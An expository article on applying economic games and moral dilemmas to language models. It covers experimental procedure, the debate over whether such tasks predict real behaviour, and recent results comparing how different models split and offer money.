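# Applying economic games and moral dilemmas to language models

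## The games, the dilemmas and how they are put to a model

Economic games are short tasks in which people divide, risk or pool a sum of money under fixed rules. Experimenters have used them for more than forty years to study fairness, generosity and trust. They use moral dilemmas to study judgements about harm. A person reads a story in which every option leaves somebody worse off, and states which option is right. Researchers have recently begun to give both kinds of task to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from very large bodies of text to continue whatever text they receive. *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (Lu, Aleta and colleagues, 2024) lists more than two dozen such papers on games alone.

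This kind of experiment produces a line of text, such as an offer of $5. How much that line reveals about the model depends partly on the rules of the task and the procedure used to get the answer.

### Four games about money

The simplest of the four is the dictator game. One player, the dictator, receives $10 and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who must accept the split. A dictator who cares only about their own money would give nothing, but Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, which statistically pooled earlier experiments, found that people give about 28% of the sum on average. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) uses that figure as the human benchmark for language models.

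The average obscures two rather different groups. Lim and Yu (2015), in *Aging and wisdom*, report from the same meta-analysis that 36% of dictators gave nothing, while the rest gave about 43% on average. Even splits are also common. *The effects of exposure to images of others' suffering and vulnerability* describes a sample in which 260 participants gave exactly half, the most common amount. A 2014 reanalysis, recorded in FORRT's *Dictator games*, found Engel's results robust except for his coding of games in which the dictator may also take money from the recipient.

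In the ultimatum game, a proposer with $10 offers part of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A self-interested responder would accept even one cent, so a self-interested proposer who knows this would offer only that. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. Rejecting a positive offer costs the responder money, so experimenters interpret it as a willingness to pay to punish unfairness. Offers are harder to interpret, because a proposer might offer $4 out of generosity or out of fear of rejection. In the dictator game the recipient can't reject the offer, which is why Einwiller and colleagues treat giving in that game as free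 of strategy.

In the trust game, an investor and a trustee each start with $10. The investor sends *x* dollars, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee sends back *y* dollars. The investor finishes with 10 − *x* + *y* dollars and the trustee with 10 + 3*x* − *y*. If both players care only about money, the trustee will return nothing, and the investor, foreseeing this, will send nothing. Both then finish with $10, although they would have had $40 to share if the investor had sent everything. Researchers use the amount sent to measure trust and the share of the tripled money returned to measure trustworthiness.

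*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. On average, investors sent half of their endowment and trustees returned 37% of what they had available. Trusting was therefore slightly profitable, since $5 sent becomes $15, of which 37% is $5.55. Results vary widely between studies. *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier working paper by Johnson and Mislin, cites one study in which investors sent 31% and another in which they sent 76%. The mean is again a poor description of the typical player. In the six-country survey experiment of *The determinants of trust*, 40% of investors sent exactly half, 28% sent everything and 5% sent nothing.

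The public goods game extends the conflict between private and common gain to a group. In the version that *Is intuition really cooperative?* describes, four players hold 40 pence each and decide how much to pay into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among the four, whoever paid in. A player who contributes *c* therefore earns

40 − *c* + 0.5 × (sum of all four contributions).

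Each penny contributed returns only half a penny to its contributor, so a self-interested player contributes nothing whatever the others do. But it pays the group two pence in total. If all four players keep their money, they have 40 pence each, and if all four contribute everything, they have 80 each. A player does best by keeping all 40 pence while the other three contribute everything, which leaves that player with 100 pence and the others with 60 each. People contribute 37.7% of their endowment on average, according to a meta-analysis of 27 studies that Lim and Yu cite.

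### Dilemmas and batteries

The best-known moral dilemma is the trolley problem, which goes back to a 1967 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot. In the switch version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and pulling a lever would divert it onto another track, where it would kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a person off a bridge into the trolley's path. Both acts kill one person to save five, but only the push takes direct personal force and uses the victim as a means of stopping the trolley, as Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) point out in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*.

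Researchers call both cases sacrificial dilemmas, and they learn most from comparing the answers to the two. A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their outcomes, should answer both cases alike. Someone who accepts a duty never to use an innocent person as a means, a typically deontological position, can pull the lever and still refuse to push. Psychologists have linked the contrast in people's answers to differences in emotional engagement and deliberation. Neuman and colleagues warn against applying that explanation to models, which have no body and no human feelings, and they compare only the structure of the answers.

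The answer to a single item may also depend on one peculiarity of the story, so researchers often use a battery, a set of items that each subject answers and that differ in the features under study. The battery of Neuman and colleagues has five parts: the pair of trolley cases, the Heinz dilemma (may a husband steal a drug he cannot afford to save his wife?), a lifeboat with nine occupants of whom only eight can survive, an ultimatum game over $100, and a prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Neuman and colleagues gave all eight models identical wording. They regard the profile of answers across matched tasks as more informative than any one answer, and they score none of the answers as correct because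 moral dilemmas seldom have a solution that everyone accepts.

### One trial from start to finish

A trial begins with choosing a model, which must be identified by version and date because companies update products without announcement, route requests to different systems or change refusal policies. Neuman and colleagues therefore treat their results as observations of specified versions during one period.

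Nearly all the models in this literature have been through post-training. After a model has learned to continue text, its developer turns it into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers. Models' caution and politeness when discussing dilemmas plausibly come from this stage, though outsiders cannot separate its effects from those of earlier training in a commercial system. Some models are also reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025), in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, had reasoning and non-reasoning models play a trust game. Telling the reasoning models to think step by step did not change their trusting behaviour, presumably because they already reasoned in steps.

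The system prompt is a standing text that the model receives before the user's message, and it usually sets the model's role. Einwiller and colleagues used "You are a helpful assistant." as their default. They also tried an empty system prompt and the long ones associated with DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini. Some of the long prompts changed the splits considerably.

Then the researcher supplies the task itself. Philip Brookins and Jason DeBacker, who gave the dictator game to GPT-3.5 in 2023, used instructions that Lu and colleagues reproduce and that run roughly as follows:

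> You have been randomly paired with a stranger whom you will never knowingly meet, and randomly chosen to decide how to split some money between you. You have €10 and the stranger has nothing. You can give the stranger any amount from €0 to €10 and keep the rest. How much do you give? Answer with only the amount.

Most of this comes from laboratory experiments with people, which use anonymity and random roles to stop participants from thinking about reputation, future favours or who deserves the money. Their effect on a model is unclear, but leaving them out would make the comparison with people less close. The final request makes the answer easy to record and keeps a non-reasoning model from writing any deliberation before it names a number.

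Einwiller and colleagues let each model answer freely. Their task was a template with blanks for the amount and the unit, set to $10 by default. They wrote ten neutral wordings of it by hand because they doubted that variants generated by another language model would stay neutral.

In games with two active players, the researcher also has to choose the other player, and this choice can change what a self-interested player should do. Li and colleagues had the model play investor for ten rounds against a simple program that always returned a fixed share of the tripled money, either none, half or all of it. When the program returned half, every $10 sent came back as $15, so an investor who sent everything in each round ended with $150, and one who sent nothing ended with $100. The textbook prediction of sending nothing assumes that the trustee is self-interested too, so following it against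 this program would be a mistake.

The model now produces its answer by sampling. At each step it assigns a score *z* to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software converts the scores into probabilities with a setting called temperature, *T*:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

It then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Suppose that at temperature 1 the next token is "5" with probability 0.8 and "3" with probability 0.2. At temperature 0.5 the chance of "5" rises to about 0.94, and at temperature 2 it falls to about 0.67. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance of drawing the most likely token approaches 1. The spread of a model's answers therefore depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses, which has no equivalent in experiments with people. Einwiller and colleagues kept the default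 of 1.0 to imitate ordinary use and ran each of the ten wordings ten times, for up to 100 answers per model and condition.

Researchers must then turn the text into a number. A few lines of code can do this when the reply is a single number, but free-form answers have to be interpreted. Einwiller and colleagues used the same model that had produced the answer to interpret it. In a second request, the model reported in a fixed format how much the agent had kept, how much it had given, and whether the answer was a refusal. To keep the procedure simple, they did not use a panel of several judges, so they would not notice if a model systematically misread its own answers. For the dilemmas, Neuman and colleagues recorded the direction of each choice and the main reason the model stated, but did not treat that reason as the hidden cause of the choice.

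Handling refusals is the last step in the procedure, but an important one. In Brookins and DeBacker's prisoner's dilemma, about 28% of replies contained no clear choice. Einwiller and colleagues drop refusals and malformed answers from the analysis. When a model declines, Neuman and colleagues press it until it chooses or has clearly held to its refusal.

These policies can give different results from the same model. If 47 of 100 replies to a prisoner's dilemma cooperate, 25 defect and 28 are unclear, a researcher who drops the unclear ones reports 65% cooperation. Had the model made a choice in those 28 cases too, the rate could have been anywhere from 47% to 75%. Pressing the model for an answer also has a drawback, because it changes the prompt.

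### Nothing at stake

People who play these games in a laboratory usually keep the money they earn, which is a large part of the case for using games. In *Cultures of Kindness*, Johnson and Mislin criticise a well-known survey question, whether most people can be trusted, partly because respondents have nothing at stake and so may not think carefully about their answer. They recommend the trust game instead because the sender risks real dollars. Payment details do influence people. In Johnson and Mislin's later analysis, the amount sent varied with whether the experimenter paid participants at random and whether they faced a simulated counterpart.

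When a language model plays the dictator game, neither the model nor a stranger receives any of the $10. Real money would not help much, since the model has nothing to spend it on. The game in effect becomes hypothetical, the kind of question it was meant to improve on.

The self-interested benchmark loses much of its meaning when no real money is at stake. A person who gives away $5 is $5 poorer, which is why the gift counts as generous, but a model gives up the same amount whether it writes "5" or "0". The models that Einwiller and colleagues tested mostly split evenly, and the possible explanations they list include a lack of self-interest or goals, biases from training, and a reliance on fairness as the safe answer.

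One remedy is to give the model a goal in the prompt. Li and colleagues instructed their models to be helpful, to maximise profit or to seek risk, which makes the benchmark well defined again. The experiment then measures how competently a model pursues that goal, and provides less evidence about any preference it had beforehand.

This problem is smaller for the dilemmas, because a student who answers the trolley problem on a questionnaire is also responding to a hypothetical situation. This makes human and model answers more comparable, but it also weakens the link between answers and conduct for both.

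### One subject, asked a hundred times

Suppose dictators' gifts have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The standard error of the average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers, so for 100 people it is 2 points. If the 100 people are a random draw from some population, the standard error measures how far their average probably lies from the population's.

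For 100 answers from one model, the error is also 2 points, but it measures only how precisely the researcher knows that model's average answer to that prompt at that temperature. Collecting 10,000 answers reduces the error to 0.2 points at little expense, but the researcher learns nothing more about other models or about people. A significance test that compares 100 answers from one model with answers from 100 human participants wrongly treats the two as samples of the same kind.

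Neuman and colleagues do not estimate statistical differences between populations of models, because a commercial system keeps changing and is not a fixed sample. They also decline to infer how common a moral view is among the people who wrote the training data. They say that repeating a prompt can show that an answer is stable, but that even a stable answer depends on the prompt and the sampling settings.

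Varying the wording helps, though by less than one might expect from the number of answers. The 100 answers of Einwiller and colleagues form ten groups of ten, one group per wording. They count as nearly 100 observations of how the model handles the task in general if wording hardly matters, but as little more than ten if it matters a great deal. Adding models has a similar limit. Eight well-known systems are not a random draw from all possible systems, and since their training texts probably overlap heavily, agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among eight strangers. Human samples have defects too, since almost 95% of the dictators in Engel's meta-analysis were students, but each student is still a separate person.

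A person who is asked the same question a hundred times remembers the earlier answers and may try to be consistent with them, whereas a model that starts each time from an empty conversation cannot. This makes it easier to test models than people for reliability, the degree to which a test gives the same result when someone repeats it or rewords it without changing its meaning. A model may be consistent under repetition but not rewording, giving the same answer to one wording every time and a different answer to another.

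Reliability is a weaker requirement than validity. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the trait it is said to measure, such as whether sending money in a trust game reflects trust or a taste for gambling. One check is convergent validity, the agreement between different tests of the same trait. If the game measures trust, investors who send a lot should also say on a questionnaire that most people can be trusted, but studies of humans conflict on whether they do. External validity, which some authors call ecological validity, is the degree to which a result holds for behaviour outside the test. A model that answers "$5" in every wording on every occasion has a reliable answer, but this consistency does not establish any of the three kinds of validity.

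### Simulating people and characterising a model

Researchers put these tasks to models for two purposes, and the evidence that would satisfy one purpose can be worthless for the other.

Some researchers want to use language models in place of human participants. Lu and colleagues list lower cost, closer control over conditions and fewer ethical difficulties as advantages, and they review simulations in which a language model decides the moves of every member of an artificial society. For this use, simulated participants should resemble people in more than their average behavior. In the dictator game, for example, they should include the third or so who give nothing as well as those who give half. They should also reproduce differences between groups of people, in experiments whose results the model could not have learned from its training text.

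Others want to know how the model itself behaves before relying on it, as they would with any component. Li and colleagues, writing for companies that are deciding whether to replace one model with another, worry that a newer system may be better at benchmarks but worse at judging when trust is worthwhile. For this purpose, what matters is whether a model's answer stays the same when the question is reworded, agrees with its answers to related tasks, and carries over to situations in which it acts on somebody's behalf, rather than whether it resembles a person's answer.

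Some experiments test how well a model simulates people and others test how the model itself behaves, but published work does not always separate these aims. A model that always gives exactly half is a bad simulation of human dictators, though its own behaviour may be very easy to characterise. If a model reproduces the full human spread of gifts when a researcher assigns it a hundred different personas, it can imitate how people play, but its behaviour without a persona is still unknown. In their instructions for the prisoner's dilemma, Brookins and DeBacker asked the model to pretend to be a human. A cooperative reply to that request is evidence about how the model portrays people, and a claim about the model's own readiness to cooperate would need trials without it.

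## How well these tasks predict what people do

Economists and psychologists were arguing about what these tasks measure long before anyone gave them to a language model. Much of the disagreement is about external validity, meaning whether behavior in the tasks predicts behavior elsewhere. For example, a student who gives $5 to a stranger in a laboratory may not give to a charity collector outside. Researchers have tested this by changing small features of the tasks and by comparing how the same people behave in the laboratory and in ordinary situations.

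### When the dictator may also take

In the ordinary dictator game, giving nothing is the most selfish choice available. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) let some dictators take money from the other player as well. The players were students at the University of Maryland. Every player received $5, and each dictator received another $5 to allocate in steps of 50 cents. In the baseline group, which could not take money, 17 of 24 dictators (71%) gave something. In a second group, which could take $1, the share who gave fell to 35%. In a third group, which could take up to $5, only 10% gave anything, and the median dictator took $4.50.

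This is hard to explain by a fixed preference for fairness. A dictator who gives $1 when she could have kept everything presumably prefers being a dollar poorer to leaving the other player with less, so the option to take money should attract only people who would otherwise have given nothing. List tentatively suggests that players use the range of options to judge which social norm applies. Giving nothing looks entirely selfish when it is the least generous option, but fairly decent when the player could have taken $5.

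List's baseline group was small, but *Dictator game giving* (Bardsley, 2008) also found that a taking option could reverse people's generosity. Bardsley thinks the data favour treating dictator giving as an artefact of the experiment, produced by cues about what the experimenter wants to see. List draws a less drastic conclusion, because many of his dictators did not make the most selfish choice even when they could take money. In a fourth group, both players first earned their money by sorting charity mailings for half an hour, and two thirds of the dictators neither gave nor took. Each of them could have taken $5, but a researcher who recorded only gifts would score them all as selfish.

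A simple model can account for both the giving and its disappearance. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, use a standard formula for a person who dislikes falling short of a social norm. Applied to the dictator game, it makes the dictator's utility

*u* = *x* − *γ*(*c* − *c*\*)², whenever *c* is below *c*\*.

Here *x* is the money the dictator ends up with, *c* is the gift, *c*\* is the gift that the norm prescribes, and *γ* measures how much the dictator minds falling short of the norm. With $10 to divide, a norm of $5 and *γ* = 0.25, the best choice is to give $3. If adding an option to take money lowers the norm to zero, the same dictator, with the same *γ*, does best by taking $2. The formula leaves out the recipient's welfare, yet in the ordinary game this dictator looks just like someone who cares about the recipient.

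### Observers, labels and everyday analogies

List had earlier published a widely cited critique with Steven Levitt, in 2007. *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) summarises the critique as identifying six obstacles to generalising from the games. Experimenters scrutinise the players, and the players' choices are seldom truly anonymous. Context matters, and experimenters cannot control all of it. The stakes and the participants differ from those in life. The experiment also artificially restricts the options and the time horizon.

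Elizabeth Hoffman and her colleagues tested the first two obstacles in the 1990s by hiding each dictator's choice even from the experimenter. Dictators privately opened envelopes containing banknotes and blank slips of paper, removed what they wanted to keep, and returned envelopes of equal thickness. About two thirds left nothing for the other player. List cites their 1996 paper for the finding that dictators act almost entirely in their own interest when they are anonymous and the instructions are neutral. He adds that giving rises substantially when the instructions use loaded words or give information about the recipient.

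The name of a game can also change how people play it. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Liberman, Samuels and Ross had people play the same prisoner's dilemma under two titles. About two thirds cooperated in the "Community Game" and about one third in the "Wall Street Game". The title seems to change mostly what players expect from each other, rather than how kind they are. In *Social Framing Effects* (2012), Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues found that the effect of a similar label vanished when only one of the two players controlled their own action. Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2013) then found no effect of such labels in three large dictator experiments, where the other player has no move to make.

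Changing the verbs, however, can change what people do. Capraro and Vanzo (2019), in *The Power of Moral Words*, gave 567 people a choice between keeping 50 cents and letting the other player have it, and described the actions with one of six terms ranging from "steal" to "donate". The wording changed how many people let the other player have the money. Separate participants rated how wrong or right each word sounded, and these ratings could explain the differences. Expectations about the other player cannot be the cause, since this was again a dictator game.

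People given the same neutral instructions may still interpret a game differently. After running games in several small-scale societies, Joseph Henrich and colleagues suggested in 2001 that players facing an unfamiliar task had asked themselves, "What familiar situation is this game like?" In *Thoughts about the Dictator and Trust Game*, Detemple (2024) had 600 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and ethnicity, play both games and then name the everyday situation that each role most resembled. Three assistants, who did not know how anyone had played, sorted the answers into categories such as charity, tipping, parenting, gambling and dealings with friends.

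Two randomly chosen participants had an 84% chance of naming situations from different categories for the dictator game, and up to 88% for the trust game. About 30% of those deciding how much to send in the trust game thought of something that involved no other person, such as a scratch card or the stock market. A player who thinks of scratch cards and one who thinks of lending a car to a friend may send the same amount, but they probably aren't both showing trust. Participants had to pass comprehension questions first, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the variety.

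Detemple asked players for their associations after they had made their choices, because a pilot had shown that asking beforehand made people more generous. Some answers may therefore be justifications after the fact. The order of the two games influenced the associations, but calling the task a "community decision situation" did not shift them systematically. Play in the games correlated more strongly with what people reported doing in life when their association matched the economist's interpretation, for example when they thought of charity in the dictator game.

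### From the laboratory to the street

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez made the most systematic attempt to compare how people behave in games with how they behave outside them. They recruited 363 people in London, mostly current and former students, for three sessions in one week. In the first, participants reported how often they had done things such as giving to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. In the second, they played seven games for money, including dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. The third was a decoy task about consumer products. After it, each person received £30 in notes and coins and left the laboratory unaccompanied.

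Outside, a research assistant made one of five requests of each person. The share who did what he asked was 88% for helping to carry two large boxes to the basement, 70% for lending a phone, and, for donations, 58% for a children's charity, 33% for an environmental charity and 50% for the laboratory's own research.

Play in the games hardly predicted any of this. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez calculated 48 correlations between decisions in the games and behaviour outside them, and only one was statistically significant. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce two or three. The games were slightly better correlated with self-reported past behaviour, with three of the eight game decisions correlating with it, though never above 0.2. Decisions in different games were more closely related to one another. Most of those correlations were significant, and six exceeded 0.4. This would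 usually count as evidence of convergent validity, but whatever the games had in common hardly predicted behaviour outside them.

However, each comparison was small. Each request went to between 44 and 73 people, and some game roles had data for only half of them. With 50 people, a correlation must reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed weak relationships. It is better evidence that the tasks don't strongly predict behavior than that they don't predict it at all.

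Earlier studies suggest a weak relationship. The published version of *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2019) added a meta-analysis of this literature. In that analysis, 39.7% of the reported correlations between laboratory and field behaviour were significant and the average correlation was 0.14, according to *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023). At that average, play in a game accounts for about 2% of the variation in field behaviour. The average may be too high, since journals prefer positive results and most of the studies paired a single game with a single field behaviour.

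*Using Experimental Economics to Measure Social Capital and Predict Financial Decisions* (Karlan, 2005) reports one of the better-known cases in which play in a game predicted later behaviour. The participants were 864 members of a lending programme for poor women in Ayacucho, Peru. In the trust game, both players received three coins, worth about a dollar in total, which was a substantial part of a day's income for many of them. The administrator doubled whatever the first player sent, and the second player chose how much to return. When Karlan checked loan records one year later, second players who had returned a larger share were more likely to have repaid their loans.

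First players who sent more coins in the trust game saved less and had more trouble repaying their loans. If sending coins measured trust, they should have saved more, because members' savings served as collateral for each other's loans and saving with the programme meant trusting one's fellow borrowers. Sending lost money on average, with 0.89 of a coin coming back for each coin sent, and Karlan suspects that the people who sent more were gamblers. Contributions in a public goods game did not predict repayment. Answers to three survey questions about trust, fairness and helping, with no money at stake, predicted both repayment and saving. One of these questions is the one that Johnson and Mislin criticised.

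Karlan's positive result may be partly because the game resembled the loans. In both, a woman receives money and decides how much to hand back, and three quarters of the pairs came from the same lending group. Wang and Navarro-Martinez tested whether resemblance matters, using four versions of the dictator game and a later encounter with a charity collector in a university square. The first version was the standard game with another student as recipient. The second replaced the student with a charity, the third required participants to earn the money first, and the fourth had them hand it to a collector standing at the laboratory door with a bucket.

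The correlation with the later donation was 0.21 for the standard game and slightly lower when the recipient was a charity. It rose to about 0.58 when participants had earned their money, and to 0.65 with the collector at the door. In the second version, where the recipient was a charity and the money was a gift from the experimenter, people who later gave nothing in the square donated an average of €1.96 of their €5. Each correlation comes from about 100 people, and the jump to 0.58 is too large to attribute to chance.

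It is less clear what the 0.65 measures, because by the fourth version the laboratory task was almost the same request that participants would hear again a few days later. The high figure partly shows that people respond to similar requests in similar ways. The added details did not improve prediction of a second behaviour, clicking an emailed link about volunteering. If the richer game had measured a general disposition to help, it should have predicted the clicking better too.

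### A choice about mice

The best-known test of whether responses to moral dilemmas predict behavior is *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018). According to a critical commentary by Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019), 208 participants first answered hypothetical trolley problems about people. Some then had to decide whether to let five mice receive an electric shock or redirect it to a single mouse, without knowing that the shock was fake. The others only imagined the same choice.

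The paper's abstract, reproduced by Marginal Revolution in *How do people actually behave when faced with trolley problems?* (2018), reports that participants who imagined the choice were twice as likely to leave the single mouse alone as those who believed it was real. Participants' answers to trolley problems did not predict who would redirect the shock in the real case, but they did predict some of what people thought and felt about the decision. In a press release that Medical Xpress published as *People make different moral choices in imagined versus real-life situations* (2018), Bostyn suggests that people answering a hypothetical question are free to pick the most socially acceptable option because they do not have to live with the consequences. Participants who had pressed the button to redirect the shock often seemed apologetic afterwards.

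A lack of correlation between people's answers and their actions is a bigger problem than a difference in averages. If everyone were somewhat more willing to act in reality than on paper, a researcher could correct for the difference and still tell who was more willing than others. Without a correlation, the researcher cannot use the answers to rank people correctly.

The second result is also easier to dispute. Colman, Gold and Pulford point out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* (2019) that Bostyn and colleagues changed the victims from people to mice and the harm from death to electric shock. Someone who refuses to kill a person may see nothing wrong with briefly shocking a mouse, so their choices could differ even if both dilemmas were hypothetical. The comparison between imagined and real mice avoids this problem because only the reality of the shock differs,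 and it supports the claim that people act differently when they think the harm is real. The claim that trolley answers predict nothing about conduct is weaker because it rests on one unusual real decision.

A dilemma can be unfamiliar to people even when it involves a realistic shock. In *Revisiting External Validity*, Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) worried that people find trolley problems amusing rather than sobering, that these problems bear little resemblance to the moral situations people face, and that they may not trigger the same mental processes. An undergraduate who is amused by the idea of stopping a trolley with a large man is probably not reasoning as she would about a dying relative's treatment.

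Hypothetical questions do sometimes predict behaviour. Kosfeld and Sharafi (2023) asked university students in Tehran hypothetical versions of several economic games and compared their answers with how they played the games themselves. The two correlated substantially, whereas most questions about general attitudes did not predict play. This suggests that the lack of stakes weakens prediction only to a limited extent when the imagined choice closely matches the real one, although the real choice here was also made in a game.

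Even if every answer to the dilemmas matched what people do, the answers could still be mislabelled. Psychologists often call the decision to sacrifice one person "utilitarian", after the form of consequentialism that counts everyone's interests equally. *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern for the greater good* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2015) reports four studies of whether the label fits. People who approved of sacrifice were more tolerant of clear wrongdoing in business and scored higher on psychopathic traits within the normal range. They also agreed more with egoism, identified less with humanity as a whole and gave less money to charity. Approving of sacrifice was not associated with typically utilitarian views about helping distant strangers.

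Someone may be willing to push the man because they care a lot about the five or because they care little about the one. Both motives lead to the same answer, so telling them apart requires a different question, such as whether the person would give up their own money for strangers abroad. Only someone with the first motive has a reason to say yes.

### What the tasks are for

Defenders of these tasks reply that critics hold them to the wrong standard. Colman and colleagues think moral reasoning is worth studying however it relates to behaviour. On this view, comparing the footbridge case with the switch case is meant to show how much the manner of the killing affects people's judgement, not to predict what anyone would do on a footbridge. The strangeness of the story helps by removing other considerations. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* itself grants that hypothetical dilemmas are valuable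 for understanding how people think about morality.

Economists can make a similar case for abstract games. When an experimenter changes one rule and behaviour changes, the rule is very likely the cause. Causes are rarely this clear in everyday settings. List himself relied on this control to show that the option to take matters, keeping everything else in his experiment the same.

Economists have often presented these games as relevant to ordinary life. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, reviewed the papers in leading economics journals that used the games without adding context or field data. Of 52 papers, 34 named real settings to which the games should relate, among them charity, tipping and friends splitting a restaurant bill. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla also describe how vagueness about where the games apply makes it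 hard for field results to count against them. If a field behaviour doesn't correlate with play, a researcher can say that the game was about something else, and if it does, an analogy is easy to find.

The defence works for claims about what changes an answer, such as the effect of adding a taking option or replacing a lever with a push. It does not cover claims about what a particular person is like. To call somebody generous because she gave $5 is to imply something about how she will act elsewhere, and the human evidence gives that inference little support unless the other situation closely resembles the test. Calling a language model fair or utilitarian because of its answers is the same kind of claim, so the problems that undermine it for people need checking for models as well:

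1. Missing stakes: does the model choose differently when it believes that its choice will move real money or cause real harm than when the choice is openly hypothetical?
2. Scrutiny: do its answers change when the prompt implies that someone is testing or watching it, or when it works this out for itself?
3. Framing: does it still give the same amount if the researcher renames the game, swaps "give" for another verb or adds an option to take, and does it judge a dilemma the same way in different words?
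4. Imported context: which familiar situation does the model's reply draw on, such as a charity appeal, a bet or a textbook experiment, and does the answer change when the prompt suggests another?
5. Weak prediction: how strongly do the answers correlate with what the same model does in other tasks, including tasks that look nothing like the test?
6. One answer with several possible motives: is there a second task in which concern for others, obedience to a norm and plain caution would lead to different choices, and which of them does the model's choice fit?

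## How language models split, offer and entrust money

Economists began giving these games to language models in 2023. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), John Horton had models choose between two fixed allocations. One allocation might give the dictator 600 and the other player 400. In a later version of the paper, which tested newer models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek tended to favour the larger total, while Llama 3 chose more selfishly.

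Brookins and DeBacker found GPT-3.5 fairer than people in the dictator game. Mei and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT-4's play with people's in several games, and Xie and colleagues (2024) had models play the trust game. Most of these early studies tested whether a model resembles an average person. Developers have since replaced the models, and researchers now vary the stakes, the opponent and the number of rounds.

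### When the recipient must accept

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, ran the dictator game on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and collected about 120 replies from each. Most models gave close to half the money. The exceptions were Google's Gemma 3, which never gave anything, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which usually gave very little.

Gemma 3 was able to split money evenly. In a control task called the pie game, one player divides the money into two portions and the other chooses which to take, so even a selfish player should make the portions equal. Gemma 3 made them roughly equal. The size of the pot made no meaningful difference to how much any model gave, but the role a model was assigned sometimes mattered. Mistral Small 3.1 gave about 44% when asked to play the dictator, but recommended giving about 1% when asked to advise the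 dictator.

Two models justified their choices in Cook and colleagues' dictator game with reasoning that fits the ultimatum game. Phi 4, a Microsoft model, justified a gift of 40% on the grounds that such offers "are commonly accepted". Gemma 3 justified giving almost nothing by betting that the recipient would accept something rather than nothing. In that game, a recipient who refused left all the money to the dictator, so a refusal could not hurt the dictator. The stated reasons may not have caused the choices, but they give little support to the idea that Phi 4 cared about the recipient and Gemma 3 did not.

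Most of the models that Einwiller and colleagues tested also gave about half, which is more than people give on average. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) directly compared four models with human subjects and found that GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen gave significantly more than people did.

### When the responder can refuse

A proposer who fears rejection should offer more in the ultimatum game than she would give as a dictator. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested ten models for this difference. They adapted an ultimatum experiment that Andersen and colleagues had run in villages in Northeast India, where proposers divided sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees. The largest sum was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. Polachek and colleagues added a dictator version and a stake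 of 200,000 rupees, and asked each model 150 times per condition.

The table shows the average share that each model gave or offered at the four stakes used with people.

| Player | Gave as dictator | Offered in ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 31% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 37% |
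| GPT-4o | 46% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 23% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 37% | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 2% |
| People in India | not tested | 19% |

Two of the model names are uncertain because the paper gives them as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, but the appendix lists the identifiers of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The newest models in the table date from late 2025.

Only the first five models offered more in the ultimatum game than they gave as dictators. Polachek and colleagues infer that the other five failed to grasp the threat of rejection. That may be right, but the wording of the prompts could also explain the result. Andersen and colleagues had written their instructions to encourage low offers, which is why people offered only 19% instead of the usual 40%. The instructions state that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount, so the smallest offer would earn the proposer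 the most. The dictator prompt contains a shorter version of this advice. GPT-4 gave 49% as a dictator but offered only 23% in the ultimatum game. It could have been responding to the longer argument for low offers, and the drop may have little to do with how well it understood the game.

The prompts also begin by asking the model to respond as if it were human. An offer of 45% may therefore be an imitation of typical human behaviour, and an offer of 4% may be the effect of the hint. Neither is good evidence of what the model would offer without a role or a hint.

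Larger stakes affected models differently from people. The share that people offered fell from 24% at 20 rupees to 12% at 20,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose share also fell with every increase in stakes, and it started at 6%. Nine of the ten models offered less if the prompt gave them 493 rupees of prior wealth, although prior wealth had made no significant difference to people's offers.

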